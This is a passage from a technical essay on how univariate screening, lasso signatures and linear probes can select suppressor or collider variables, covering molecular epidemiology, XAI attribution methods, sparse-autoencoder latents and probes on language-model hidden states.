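- The Markov condition and faithfulness hold, so that the independences in the data are exactly those the graph implies.
- The exposure influences at least one measured molecule.
- As the sample grows, the selection method finds exactly the molecules whose true weights are not zero.

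The lasso satisfies the last assumption only under certain conditions, including a suitable choice of penalty. The first assumption can also be doubtful in practice. Menni and colleagues found that people with more urate in their blood at the start of two other studies tended to gain more weight afterwards. Urate, one of their four replicated metabolites, may therefore reflect something that precedes weight gain.

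Without screening, the researcher fits one regression on all measured molecules,

$$E = \alpha_0 + N^{T}\alpha + W^{T}\theta + \varepsilon,$$

with a lasso penalty on $\alpha$ but none on $\theta$, so that the common causes always stay in the model. The signature is $N^T\alpha$. With screening, the researcher first fits a separate regression for each molecule,

$$E = \gamma_j + \delta_j N_j + W^{T}\rho_j + \epsilon_j,$$

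and keeps the molecules for which a test rejects $\delta_j = 0$ after a correction for multiple testing. The lasso then sees only those molecules. "Univariate" therefore means that each regression contains one molecule, though it also contains $W$.

### Selection without screening

Theorem 1 concerns a measured molecule $M$ that the exposure does not influence. Suppose that $M$ either influences some descendant $D$ of the exposure or shares an unmeasured cause with it:

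$$E \to \cdots \to D \leftarrow M \qquad \text{or} \qquad E \to \cdots \to D \leftarrow \nu \to M .$$

According to the theorem, the unscreened signature will include $M$, given enough data, if the researcher has measured $D$, a descendant of $D$, or an ancestor of $D$ that the exposure influences.

In the proof, every path between $E$ and $M$ passes through either $W$, which the regression holds fixed, or a collider, so $M$ is independent of $E$ given $W$ alone. But the full regression also holds $D$ fixed, which opens the path at $D$. By faithfulness, $E$ and $M$ are then dependent, so $M$ has a non-zero weight.

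Wu and Viallon illustrate this with a graph of 19 molecules, one measured common cause and two unmeasured causes. The exposure influences ten molecules, four of them directly. One of those four, $M_{17}$, is unmeasured. With unlimited data, the unscreened regression selects 11 molecules. Five are descendants of the exposure ($M_1$, $M_3$, $M_6$, $M_{11}$ and $M_{18}$), and the exposure does not influence the other six ($M_2$, $M_7$, $M_9$, $M_{14}$, $M_{15}$ and $M_{19}$). The regression selects $M_{19}$ even though the collider on its path, $M_{17}$, is unmeasured, because it includes $M_{18}$, a descendant of $M_{17}$, and holding $M_{18}$ fixed opens the path.

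### A correction to Theorem 1

As worded, Theorem 1 is too broad, because the same regression that opens a path at $D$ may block it somewhere else. In the graph $E \to C \to D \leftarrow M$, with all three molecules measured, holding $D$ fixed opens the path at $D$. But the regression also holds $C$ fixed, and $C$ is the middle of a chain, so the path stays blocked and $M$ has zero weight. Wu and Viallon's proof relies on the claim that adding variables does not close a path opened by holding a collider fixed, which is false if one of those variables is a non-collider on the path.

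The clause about ancestors is also wrong, because holding an ancestor of a collider fixed cannot open a path at that collider. If $D$ and everything it influences are unmeasured, the path stays blocked when $C$ is measured.

The weights are easy to calculate for small linear graphs. In the table below, every arrow has a coefficient of 1 and every independent source of variation has variance 1. Theorem 1 as worded predicts a non-zero weight for $M$ in every row.

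| Graph | Molecules in the regression | Weight of $M$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $E \to D \leftarrow M$ | $D$, $M$ | −1/2 |
| $E \to C \to D \leftarrow M$ | $D$, $M$ | −1/3 |
| $E \to C \to D \leftarrow M$ | $C$, $D$, $M$ | 0 |
| $E \to C \to D \leftarrow M$ | $C$, $M$ | 0 |
| $E \to C \to D \leftarrow M$, with an unmeasured common cause of $C$ and $D$ | $C$, $D$, $M$ | 1/5 |

In the last row, including $C$ no longer prevents collider bias in the regression, because $C$ is a collider on another path, $E \to C \leftarrow \nu \to D \leftarrow M$, which opens when both $C$ and $D$ are held fixed. Unmeasured common causes are probably widespread in biology, so the theorem's conclusion may often hold for reasons other than its stated condition.

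The corrected statement uses the Markov blanket. Given enough data, the unscreened regression selects a non-descendant $M$ exactly when $M$ belongs to the Markov blanket of $E$ among the measured variables. In terms of the graph, there must be a path from $E$ to $M$ with two properties:

- every measured variable between them on the path is a collider;
- every unmeasured collider on the path influences some measured variable other than $M$.

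The two structures in Theorem 1 meet this condition if $D$ or one of its descendants is measured and every variable between $E$ and $D$ is unmeasured. If everything is measured, the only non-descendants the regression selects, apart from the common causes it adjusts for, are molecules that directly influence a child of the exposure.

Wu and Viallon add a "recursive" property, which needs a similar restriction. If the unscreened regression selects $M_1$, they write, it will also select any $M_2$ that influences $M_1$ or shares an unmeasured cause with it. This is true if the path reaches $M_1$ through an arrow pointing into it, as in

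$$E \to D \leftarrow \nu \to M_1 \leftarrow M_2 ,$$

where $M_1$ is a collider and holding it fixed opens the path. But in $E \to D \leftarrow M_1 \leftarrow M_2$, $M_1$ is the middle of a chain. Holding it fixed blocks the path, and $M_2$ has zero weight.

These errors affect the expected number of non-causal molecules without screening, but not the main conclusion that such molecules can enter, because one valid case is enough to show that. The list of 11 molecules also remains valid, since Wu and Viallon obtained the same set in simulations. As of early December 2026, the paper appears to have no revised version or published reply.

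### Selection with screening

Theorem 2 states that, given enough data, the screened signature contains only descendants of the exposure and includes all of the exposure's measured children. This theorem does not depend on Theorem 1.

The proof first shows that the screen keeps exactly the measured descendants. Suppose that a molecule is associated with the exposure $E$ once $W$ is held fixed. By the Markov condition, there is an open path between them. The path must begin with an arrow out of $E$, because all the causes of $E$ are in $W$, and holding $W$ fixed blocks any path that begins with an arrow into $E$. The path also contains no collider, because the single-molecule regression holds no other molecule fixed and so leaves any collider closed. Every arrow therefore points away from $E$, which makes the molecule a descendant. Conversely, a descendant has a directed path from $E$, and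 faithfulness ensures that the association along it does not cancel out.

The second stage can only remove molecules from this list, so it cannot bring back a non-descendant. It keeps every measured child because no other variable lies on the arrow from the exposure to that child. Under faithfulness, the two therefore remain associated whatever else the regression holds fixed.

In the 19-molecule example, nine measured descendants pass the screen. The lasso then keeps $M_1$, $M_3$, $M_6$, $M_{11}$ and $M_{18}$, the same five descendants that the unscreened regression selects. It drops $M_4$, $M_8$, $M_{12}$ and $M_{13}$, which add no information about the exposure once the other molecules are in the model. $M_3$ is not a child of the exposure, but it influences $M_6$, which is, so holding $M_6$ fixed opens the path $E \to M_6 \leftarrow M_3$. Conditioning on a collider therefore still affects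 a screened signature, though under the assumptions it can only change which descendants remain.

A researcher who wants every molecule the exposure influences should therefore use the list from the first stage. The second stage gives a shorter list that predicts the exposure equally well, but it may leave out molecules the exposure influences because they are redundant.

"Given enough data" also requires a cut-off that becomes stricter as the sample grows. If the false discovery rate stays at 5%, a few non-descendants can pass the screen at any sample size. They can then receive non-zero weights in the second stage, as they could without a screen.

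Molecules often influence one another in loops, which a causal graph does not allow. Wu and Viallon handle this by giving each molecule a separate node at each time, so that the past level of one molecule influences the later level of another. Researchers usually measure blood only once, so the earlier levels are unmeasured. In Wu and Viallon's example with two mutually dependent molecules and a third that the exposure does not influence, the regression selects all three without screening and only the first two with it. The corrected version of Theorem 1 also applies to these graphs. The regression cannot hold the unmeasured earlier levels fixed, so they cannot block a path as $C$ did above.

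### The simulations

Wu and Viallon first simulated the 19-molecule graph. They set each variable with causes in the graph to half the sum of those causes, plus normal noise. They drew 100 datasets at each of five sample sizes, from 500 to 312,500. The screen used a false discovery rate of 5%. They chose the lasso penalty by the one-standard-error rule, which takes the strongest penalty whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the minimum.

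As the sample grew, both procedures more often selected exactly the predicted sets of 11 molecules without screening and five with it. In small and moderate samples, both often included extra molecules, which is a known tendency of the lasso. On separate test sets of 10,000 observations, the unscreened signature correlated more strongly with the exposure.

They then simulated about 1,000 molecules in 1,000 people under three scenarios, again with 100 replicas. They varied the signal strength $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5. In the first two scenarios, $\beta$ is the effect of the exposure on each of its children. Sensitivity is the proportion selected among the molecules that the screened procedure would select with unlimited data. Specificity is the proportion of non-descendants that the signature leaves out.

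| Scenario | Structure | Effect of screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No colliders | 25 children of the exposure, 25 molecules that the children weakly influence, 950 unrelated molecules | Little or none |
| Shared hidden causes | 25 children, each with 5 unmeasured causes, each of which also influences 5 non-descendants; 350 unrelated molecules | Much higher specificity; lower correlation with the exposure; lower sensitivity at $\beta = 0.2$ |
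| Repeated blocks | 55 copies of the 19-molecule graph, all with the same exposure and common cause | Much higher specificity; lower sensitivity at $\beta = 0.1$ |

Wu and Viallon call the non-descendants in the second scenario "step-brothers" and the hidden causes "mothers", because a child and its step-brother share a mother but only the child descends from the exposure. The setting above has 625 step-brothers. Without screening, the signature often contained far more molecules than the exposure influences.

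In the repeated-blocks scenario, screening kept specificity perfect, but without it specificity fell as sample size and signal strength increased. The step-brothers and their equivalents have nonzero true weights, so the lasso is more likely to select them in a larger sample.

The size of the bias also depended on how the children's noise was structured. When all the children shared one additional hidden cause that did not influence any step-brother, the unscreened signature was already quite specific in most settings, probably because step-brothers are less useful when they cannot account for part of the noise. With 25 children, five mothers per child, five step-brothers per mother and $\beta = 0.2$, the best possible correlation with the exposure rises from 0.63 with the children alone to 0.83 with the step-brothers included. If the children also share the extra cause with a coefficient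 of 0.2, it rises only from 0.53 to 0.64. The step-brothers' weights are smaller too, so the lasso is more likely to set them to zero.

### Why screening can lower sensitivity

Wu and Viallon found that when screening lowered sensitivity, the cause was usually that the lasso dropped some of the children that had passed the screen, rather than that the screen had discarded weakly affected molecules.

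Without confounders, the weights in a regression of $E$ on any set $S$ of molecules are

$$\alpha_S = \text{Var}(E)\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\beta_S ,$$

where $\beta_S$ contains the effects of the exposure on the molecules and $\Sigma_S$ is their covariance matrix. Adding step-brothers to the regression leaves the effects on the children unchanged but changes the covariance matrix, and with it the children's weights. The lasso tends to remove predictors with small weights, so the same child may survive in one regression and disappear from the other.

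For $k$ children with the same effect $\beta$, separate noise of variance $r$ and an exposure of variance 1, the formula reduces to

$$\alpha = \frac{\beta}{k\beta^2 + r} .$$

The weight is larger when there is less noise. Wu and Viallon's illustration has five children, $\beta = 0.2$, seven mothers per child and 25 step-brothers per mother. Each mother adds 0.25 to a child's noise variance, and the child has another 0.25 of its own, so $r = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.2/2.2 \approx 0.09$. Including all the step-brothers in the regression provides 25 noisy readings of each mother. Subtracting these leaves 1/26 of the mother's contribution, so $r$ falls to about 0.32 and $\alpha$ rises to about 0.39.

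| Molecules in the regression | Weight of each child | Weight of each step-brother | Best correlation with $E$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five children | 0.09 | none included | 0.30 |
| The children and one step-brother for each | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
| All 1,000 molecules | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

These values come directly from the set-up that Wu and Viallon describe. The children's weights in their appendix, 0.0125, 0.06 and 0.95, do not appear to follow from that set-up. The weights increase in both versions, so the explanation still holds.

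Wu and Viallon call the larger weights an "artificial inflation" that screening prevents. The inflation is artificial only in the sense that the exposure's effects on the children have not changed. The children are better indicators of the exposure once the regression has subtracted the mothers' noise.

### Mechanism or prediction

A researcher cannot avoid this trade-off by choosing a better regression method. With unlimited data, a non-descendant has a non-zero weight because it improves the prediction given the other molecules, so removing it makes the best linear prediction worse. In finite samples the loss may be small or absent, as in some of the simulations, because estimating many extra weights adds error.

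Wu and Viallon recommend screening when the purpose of the signature is to learn which biological processes an exposure affects, because a step-brother in the signature would lead researchers to a process that the exposure does not affect. They add that this particular bias does not arise when the molecules cause the phenotype, as researchers usually assume for signatures of disease risk.

Wu and Viallon give less definite advice for biomarkers. Clinicians usually want a biomarker to be specific to the exposure, which is a reason to screen. If only accuracy matters, screening may be unnecessary, since non-causal molecules can improve prediction, at least in the population under study. Researchers disagree about whether those gains carry over to other populations. Wu and Viallon cite an argument that signatures with non-causal predictors generalise poorly, as well as recent machine-learning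 research against it.

Both recommendations still require adjusting for confounders. In the 19-molecule example, if the researcher did not adjust for the common cause $W_1$, $M_{16}$ would pass the screen and enter the signature, because the fork $E \leftarrow W_1 \to M_{16}$ makes it marginally associated with the exposure. Wu and Viallon give a real example from a study of alcohol and smoking, two habits that often go together. The two signatures had four of seven molecules in common before adjustment for the other habit and none after.

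Adjusting for covariates matters most in the screening stage. The study of ultra-processed food adjusted its univariate tests for many participant characteristics but fitted the elastic net without them. Under the assumptions of Theorem 2, this omission could not have caused a non-descendant to be selected, because the elastic net was fitted only to metabolites that had already passed the adjusted tests.

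One argument for joint models is that researchers rarely know that they have measured every common cause. *A multi-source data integration approach reveals novel associations between metabolites* compared univariate screening with a model of all variables together in patients with chronic kidney disease. The associations from the joint model were more robust to later adjustment for confounders. A joint model can adjust for a confounder that the researcher did not recognise, if the dataset contains it. Screening therefore protects against collider bias and joint modelling against unrecognised confounding, but a dataset can carry both risks.

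Evidence from diet research suggests that incomplete adjustment may be common. In *Dietary Patterns and Chronic Disease Risk* (2026), van Dam, Lim and Cornelis compared cohort studies of the DASH diet, which doctors developed to lower blood pressure, with randomized trials in which participants ate the diet for four or eight weeks. In a pooled analysis of the trials, 71 of roughly 7,000 proteins changed significantly. Eight of these were also associated with the diet in at least two cohorts. Another 22 proteins were consistently associated with the diet in at least four cohorts but did not change significantly in the trials. The trials may have been too short or too small to detect changes in these proteins. The associations may also reflect other habits of people who eat well, or effects of health on diet. A univariate screen of the cohort data cannot distinguish between these explanations.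 Van Dam and colleagues recommend feeding trials to identify the proteins that respond to diet.

Wu and Viallon list further limits. Their simulations used simple graphs, linear effects and the lasso, whereas real molecular systems may have nonlinear effects, feedback and many more variables. They also did not simulate measurement error in the exposure, which is common in studies of diet. Such error weakens true associations, so some descendants fail the screen. It can also make adjustment for confounders incomplete, which lets some non-descendants pass.

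## Why probes give weight to units unrelated to the label

The unit $A_2$ in the earlier regression and the step-brothers in Wu and Viallon's simulations are suppressor variables. They have no association with the label by themselves, but they cancel noise in another predictor. Statisticians have known about suppression since the 1940s.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who saw the model's weight on sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

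### A suppressor in two variables

Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. The simplest example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A researcher can infer from these weights that at least one channel contains the signal, but not which one.

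Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a more general version. The label $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and

$$X_1 = Z + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2 .$$

The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normal, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and are independent of $Z$. Only $X_1$ is associated with the label. The best linear classifier, scaled so that its weight vector has length 1, has the weights

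$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}} .$$

The quantity $c s_1/s_2$ is the slope in a regression of $H_1$ on $H_2$. The classifier therefore estimates the noise in $X_1$ from $X_2$ and subtracts it. If the noise terms are uncorrelated, the classifier subtracts nothing and $w_2$ is zero. If $s_2$ is small, $w_2$ can be many times larger than $w_1$.

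In a numerical example from the 2013 paper, the suppressor has twice the weight of the informative channel. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for the informative channel alone and 0.92 for the classifier that uses both channels. Part of the suppressor's large weight comes from its small scale. If we divide each channel by its standard deviation before fitting, the ratio of the weights falls from 2 to 0.43, which is the size of the correlation between the channels. A suppressor can therefore never outweigh the predictor it corrects when there are only two standardized predictors, although it can when there are more.

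### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector $w$ a filter, because it extracts an estimate $\hat{s} = w^{T}x$ of the label from the data. They contrast it with the activation pattern $a$, which describes how strongly each variable reflects that estimate:

$$x = a\hat{s} + \varepsilon, \qquad a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x)\,w}{\text{Var}(\hat{s})} .$$

Here $x$ is centred, and the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{s}$. For a single label, the denominator only rescales the pattern, so $\text{Cov}(x)w$ is enough. In the earlier example with $A_1 = E + U$ and $A_2 = U + V$, where the weights were 2/3 and −1/3, it gives

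$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{2}{3} \\ -\tfrac{1}{3} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The suppressor has a weight but no entry in the pattern.

The pattern is closely related to univariate screening. Least squares sets $w = \text{Cov}(x)^{-1}\text{Cov}(x,y)$, so $\text{Cov}(x)w$ is $\text{Cov}(x,y)$, the covariance of each unit with the label. For a label coded 0 or 1, with a share $\pi$ of positive examples, that covariance is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the difference of class means. Ranking units by the pattern of a least-squares probe therefore gives the same order as ranking them by difference of means, which doesn't require fitting a probe.

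A penalty on the weights breaks this equality. For a ridge probe with penalty $\lambda$,

$$w = \left(\text{Cov}(x) + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\text{Cov}(x,y), \qquad \text{Cov}(x)\,w = \text{Cov}(x,y) - \lambda w .$$

A suppressor's entry in the pattern is then $-\lambda$ times its weight. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights in the example are 3/8 and −1/8, and the pattern entries are 5/8 and 1/8. The penalty leaves some of the nuisance in the probe's output, and the suppressor is correlated with what remains.

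Replacing the probe's output with the label would remove this leftover entry. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, advise against this when the aim is to explain a model, because covariances with the label describe the task and would be the same for any model. A researcher interested only in the units, not the probe, can use the label.

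### Which importance scores credit suppressors

Many methods assign importance scores to the inputs of a trained model. Wilming and colleagues proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is associated with the target. This requirement was later called the "statistical association property". A method has this property if every feature it gives a non-zero score is statistically dependent on the target.

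We can check several scores on the same two-unit regression. The Shapley value in the table is the amount a unit adds to $R^2$, averaged over every order of adding the units.

| Importance score | $A_1$ | $A_2$, the suppressor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Rise in squared error when the unit's values are shuffled | 16/9 | 4/9 |
| Rise in squared error when the unit's weight is set to zero | 8/9 | 2/9 |
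| Shapley value, with the regression refitted for each subset | 7/12 | 1/12 |
| Shapley value, with the original weights kept | 2/3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the probe's average output given the unit | 0.71 | 0 |
| Pattern, $\text{Cov}(x)w$ | 1 | 0 |

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a wider range of methods in the two-variable classification problem above. The methods that credit the suppressor include:

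- gradients and integrated gradients;
- LIME, which fits a simple model around one input;
- SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features;
- permutation importance and partial dependence plots;
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would flip the prediction.

The 2026 list by Haufe and colleagues also has layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass scores backwards through a network.

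Four approaches give the suppressor exactly zero in that problem: the pattern, the standard deviation in the sixth row (FIRM), plots of the model's average output given one feature, and Shapley values based on $R^2$ with the original weights. All four use the correlations in the data, but this does not guarantee a value of zero, since one version of SHAP also uses them and gives the suppressor a nonzero value.

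The shuffling and zeroing rows show that removing $A_2$ makes the probe worse. This means that the probe depends on $A_2$, which was already clear from the weight. Anyone who validates a probe by removing its inputs could mistake this result for confirmation that $A_2$ is important.

The statistical association property suits linear relationships better than interactions, as an example from Gjølbye and colleagues shows. Let $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and let the label be positive when $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. LIME, gradients and a version of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor $x_3$. The method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose assigns importance only to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which seems right. But $x_1$ and $x_2$, like $x_3$, are each independent of the label, because only their combination is informative. Applied to one feature at a time, the property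 would therefore rule out the correct answer.

### A neuron in superposition as a collider

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues give a toy example of neurons that respond to both Python code and romance novels. Such a neuron is a collider because either kind of text can activate it. If the label is whether a text contains Python, a second neuron that responds only to romance helps to distinguish the two causes, so a probe gives this second neuron, the suppressor, a negative weight.

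Wilming and colleagues draw the causal graph with an arrow from the suppressor to the informative feature. No such arrow can exist between two neurons in the same layer, because the network computes both from the same incoming vector and neither acts on the other. The path runs through a shared upstream cause:

$$\text{Python} \to A_1 \leftarrow \text{romance} \to A_2 .$$

If a probe combines units from several layers, a unit in an earlier layer can influence one in a later layer, so a causal diagram can include a direct arrow from the earlier unit to the later one.

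The two graphs imply the same regression weights but different experimental results. Rewriting a text to remove the romance changes both neurons, and their effects on the probe partly cancel. Overwriting $A_2$ inside the network leaves $A_1$ unchanged, so nothing offsets the effect on the probe's score.

Superposition usually spreads a concept over many neurons, which can make a suppressor's weight very large. Suppose ten neurons each respond to the label, to the same nuisance and to separate noise, all with variance 1, while an eleventh responds only to the nuisance:

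$$A_i = E + U + N_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, 10), \qquad A_{11} = U .$$

The best linear probe gives each of the first ten neurons a weight of 1/11 and the eleventh a weight of −10/11. After the neurons are standardized, the eleventh's weight is still 5.8 times any other in magnitude. Including it raises $R^2$ from 0.48 to 0.91. A researcher who used the weights to identify the neurons that encode the label would pick the eleventh first, while a screen by difference of means would score it zero, apart from sampling error.

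Real suppressors are unlikely to be exactly independent of the label, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. Texts that contain Python are almost never romance novels, so a romance neuron is slightly less active on them than on other texts. If 1% of the texts without Python are romance and each class has 1,000 texts, the romance neuron would fire on about ten negative examples and no positive ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. It would pass a screen at the 5% level but fail one with a Bonferroni correction for thousands of units.

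### What sparse autoencoders change

Sparse-autoencoder latents should reduce the problem if each one responds to a single concept and the concepts occur independently. The latents are then uncorrelated, so each latent's weight in a least-squares probe is its covariance with the label divided by its variance. A latent with no marginal association with the label gets zero weight, so screening selects the same latents as the probe.

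In a toy model, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024, *A is for Absorption*) trained a sparse autoencoder with four latents on inputs built from four features that fired independently. The autoencoder recovered the features perfectly, but their directions were orthogonal in a 50-dimensional space, so it did not have to separate features in superposition.

Even a latent with one clear meaning can have several causes. Suppose a "dissatisfied customer" latent fires whenever a restaurant review criticizes the food or the service. The label is whether the review criticizes the food, which half of the reviews do, independently of whether they criticize the service. A linear regression of the label on this latent and a "criticizes the service" latent gives them weights of 1 and −1/2. The service latent is a suppressor, although nothing is in superposition. If the dictionary also has a latent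 for criticism of the food, the regression gives that latent all the weight.

Feature absorption can also bring the problem back. It affects features in a hierarchy, where one never fires without the other. In one autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues examined, a latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because it represents the word with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

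An absorbed latent responds to its own concept and to the absence of a more specific one, so it can be a collider. Suppose the label is whether a text is in French, and a dictionary has latents for "French", "legal" and "French legal text". Half of the texts are in French and half are legal, and the two properties are independent. The table gives the weights in a linear regression.

| Latents in the probe | "French" | "French legal text" | "Legal" |
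| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No absorption, without "French legal text" | 1 | not included | 0 |
| Absorption, without "French legal text" | 1 | not included | 1/2 |
| Absorption, with all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With absorption, a latent specific to French legal texts fires on them in place of the general "French" latent. A probe that lacks the specific latent gives weight to "legal", even though "legal" is independent of the label, because only legal texts can be French when the "French" latent does not fire. Including the specific latent removes the effect. In a real dictionary, the absorbed cases may be spread across many rare latents, and a probe with few examples or a strong penalty could easily miss some of them.

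### Measurements in language models

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured in two language models how far probe weights are from patterns. They had each model solve questions step by step and recorded its hidden state, the vector that passes between layers, at every token. They then copied each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The label was whether the model answered correctly in that run, and they trained 150 logistic probes to predict it, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models.

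They compared vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also computed five versions of each vector, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The "stability" rows give the cosine between the two least similar versions. All values are medians.

| Comparison | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern and difference of class means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
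| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Stability of the weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Stability of the pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agreement in the first row is largely by construction, because the pattern of a least-squares probe equals the difference of means up to scale, and a logistic probe with a mild penalty behaves similarly. The second row is more informative, with cosines of 0.30 and 0.23, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. We would expect angles this large if the probes were subtracting a lot of shared noise, which is how Mehrafarin and Konstas explain them.

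Such angles can also arise without a suppressor. If two units have independent noise and differ only in that the second has a scale ten times larger, the pattern is proportional to (1, 10) and the weights to (1, 0.1). Their cosine is only 0.20, although both units are informative and neither cancels noise in the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardized the hidden states before training but converted the weights back to the original scale for this comparison, so differences in variance between dimensions could account for part of the angle.

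Sampling noise could account for another part. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse regression probes along the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. The weight on a component is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is its sample covariance with the label, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\lambda$ the ridge penalty and $n$ the number of examples. In a finite sample the covariance is never exactly zero. Without a penalty, dividing by a very small variance can turn a chance covariance into a large weight.

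The stability figures suggest that this matters for the 150 probes, even though they had a penalty. Any two versions of a probe share three of their four training folds, so their weights would have a cosine of roughly 0.75 even if they were pure sampling noise. That is not far below the observed 0.82 and 0.84. By this rough estimate, noise could make up about two thirds of the squared length of the weight vectors. Removing it would raise the cosines with the pattern only to about 0.57 and 0.38, so noise alone probably does not explain the gap.

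We can't identify a suppressor from the angle or the formula for principal components, because suppression depends on which axes we treat as units. In the two-unit example, the principal components are proportional to $A_1 + A_2$ and $A_1 - A_2$. Both are associated with the label, so neither is a suppressor, yet a probe on them makes the same predictions as a probe on the original units. It gives the low-variance component $A_1 - A_2$ three times the weight of the other, which is useful here because the subtraction removes the nuisance. To identify a particular neuron or latent as a suppressor, a researcher would have to show that it has no marginal association with the label and that it improves predictions on new data. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured whole vectors, and the coordinates of a hidden state are not neurons or latents.

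### When a suppressor belongs in a detector

Haufe and colleagues accept that, for some purposes, a suppressor is a legitimate part of a good detector. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient has to decode their intention accurately, and it does not matter which channels help. But a surgeon who has to avoid damaging a brain function needs to know where it is. If she relied on classifier weights, she could cut tissue that supports the function while sparing unrelated tissue.

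As with the brain-computer interface, suppressors make a probe that monitors a language model for harmful requests more accurate. They can also make it less sensitive to irrelevant properties of the text. In the two-unit example, a probe on $A_1$ alone responds as strongly to the nuisance as to the label. With the suppressor, it responds only half as strongly to the nuisance. Haufe and colleagues similarly warn that giving weight to a protected attribute such as sex does not prove that a hiring model discriminates. The weight may serve to remove the attribute's influence from another feature.

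The reply holds only if the relationship between the suppressor and the unit it corrects is stable. If the two units in the example became independent in new data while keeping their variances, the probe's mean squared error would rise from 1/3 to 7/9. A probe on $A_1$ alone would have an error of 1/2 in both settings. A suppressor that helps on the training distribution can therefore increase error on a different kind of text.

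The reply fails when the goal is to find the units that encode a concept, because a suppressor encodes something else. A useful weight in a probe also doesn't make a direction a good place to edit the model. Emneby and colleagues tested this with people's years of birth in Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's activation along a direction with another person's value and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. They compared directions from an unpenalized probe and a ridge probe, and a direction trained directly on the results of such replacements.

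| Direction | Error in decoding the year | Error after the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on replacements | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The unpenalized probe decoded the year best on the data used to fit it, but replacing activations along its direction worked no better than leaving them unchanged. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the lowest error after replacement, so the comparison is biased toward the ridge probe. They attribute the unpenalized probe's failure to large weights on low-variance directions that the model barely uses. An unpenalized probe failed in the same way in a small transformer, even though the data contained every possible sequence up to the maximum length, so sampling noise cannot be the only cause.

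## Whether the label causes the activations, and why it matters

In almost every example so far, the label influences the units and not the reverse. Wu and Viallon make the same assumption about an exposure and molecules. For many probes, though, the activations influence the label. When the label is whether a model refused a request, for example, the activations come first and help produce the refusal. Both cases also occur in neuroscience, where some researchers use brain activity to predict what a person has seen and others use it to predict what the person is about to do.

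### Encoding and decoding models

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, usually one measurement at a time. A decoding model predicts the condition from all the measurements at once. A univariate screen is therefore an encoding analysis, while a probe is a decoding model, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes. Weichwald and colleagues call a measurement relevant in encoding if it is associated with the condition on its own, and relevant in decoding if it is associated with the condition given all the other measurements.

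The causal meaning of either result depends on whether the experiment is stimulus-based or response-based. In a stimulus-based experiment, the experimenter can randomize the condition, such as a sound, which comes before the brain activity. In a response-based experiment, the brain activity comes first, as when a person prepares to move the left or right hand, and the experimenter can't randomize the response.

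If the experimenter randomizes a stimulus $S$, nothing else can influence both $S$ and the brain activity. Any association between them must then be an effect of $S$. A measurement that is relevant in encoding is an effect of the stimulus, and one that is irrelevant in encoding is not. Relevance in decoding settles neither question:

- In $S \to X_1 \leftarrow X_2$, $X_2$ is relevant in decoding, although $S$ does not influence it.
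- In $S \to X_1 \to X_2$, $X_2$ is irrelevant in decoding, although $S$ does influence it.

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns against treating a decoder as a model of how the brain computes, because stimuli cause brain activity, whereas a decoder maps activity back to stimuli.

For a response $R$, even the encoding analysis is ambiguous. A measurement that is irrelevant in encoding cannot be a cause of $R$, but a relevant one may only share a cause with it. In $X_2 \leftarrow X_1 \to R$, $X_2$ is associated with the response, yet changing $X_2$ would not change $R$. Decoding can mislead in both directions here too:

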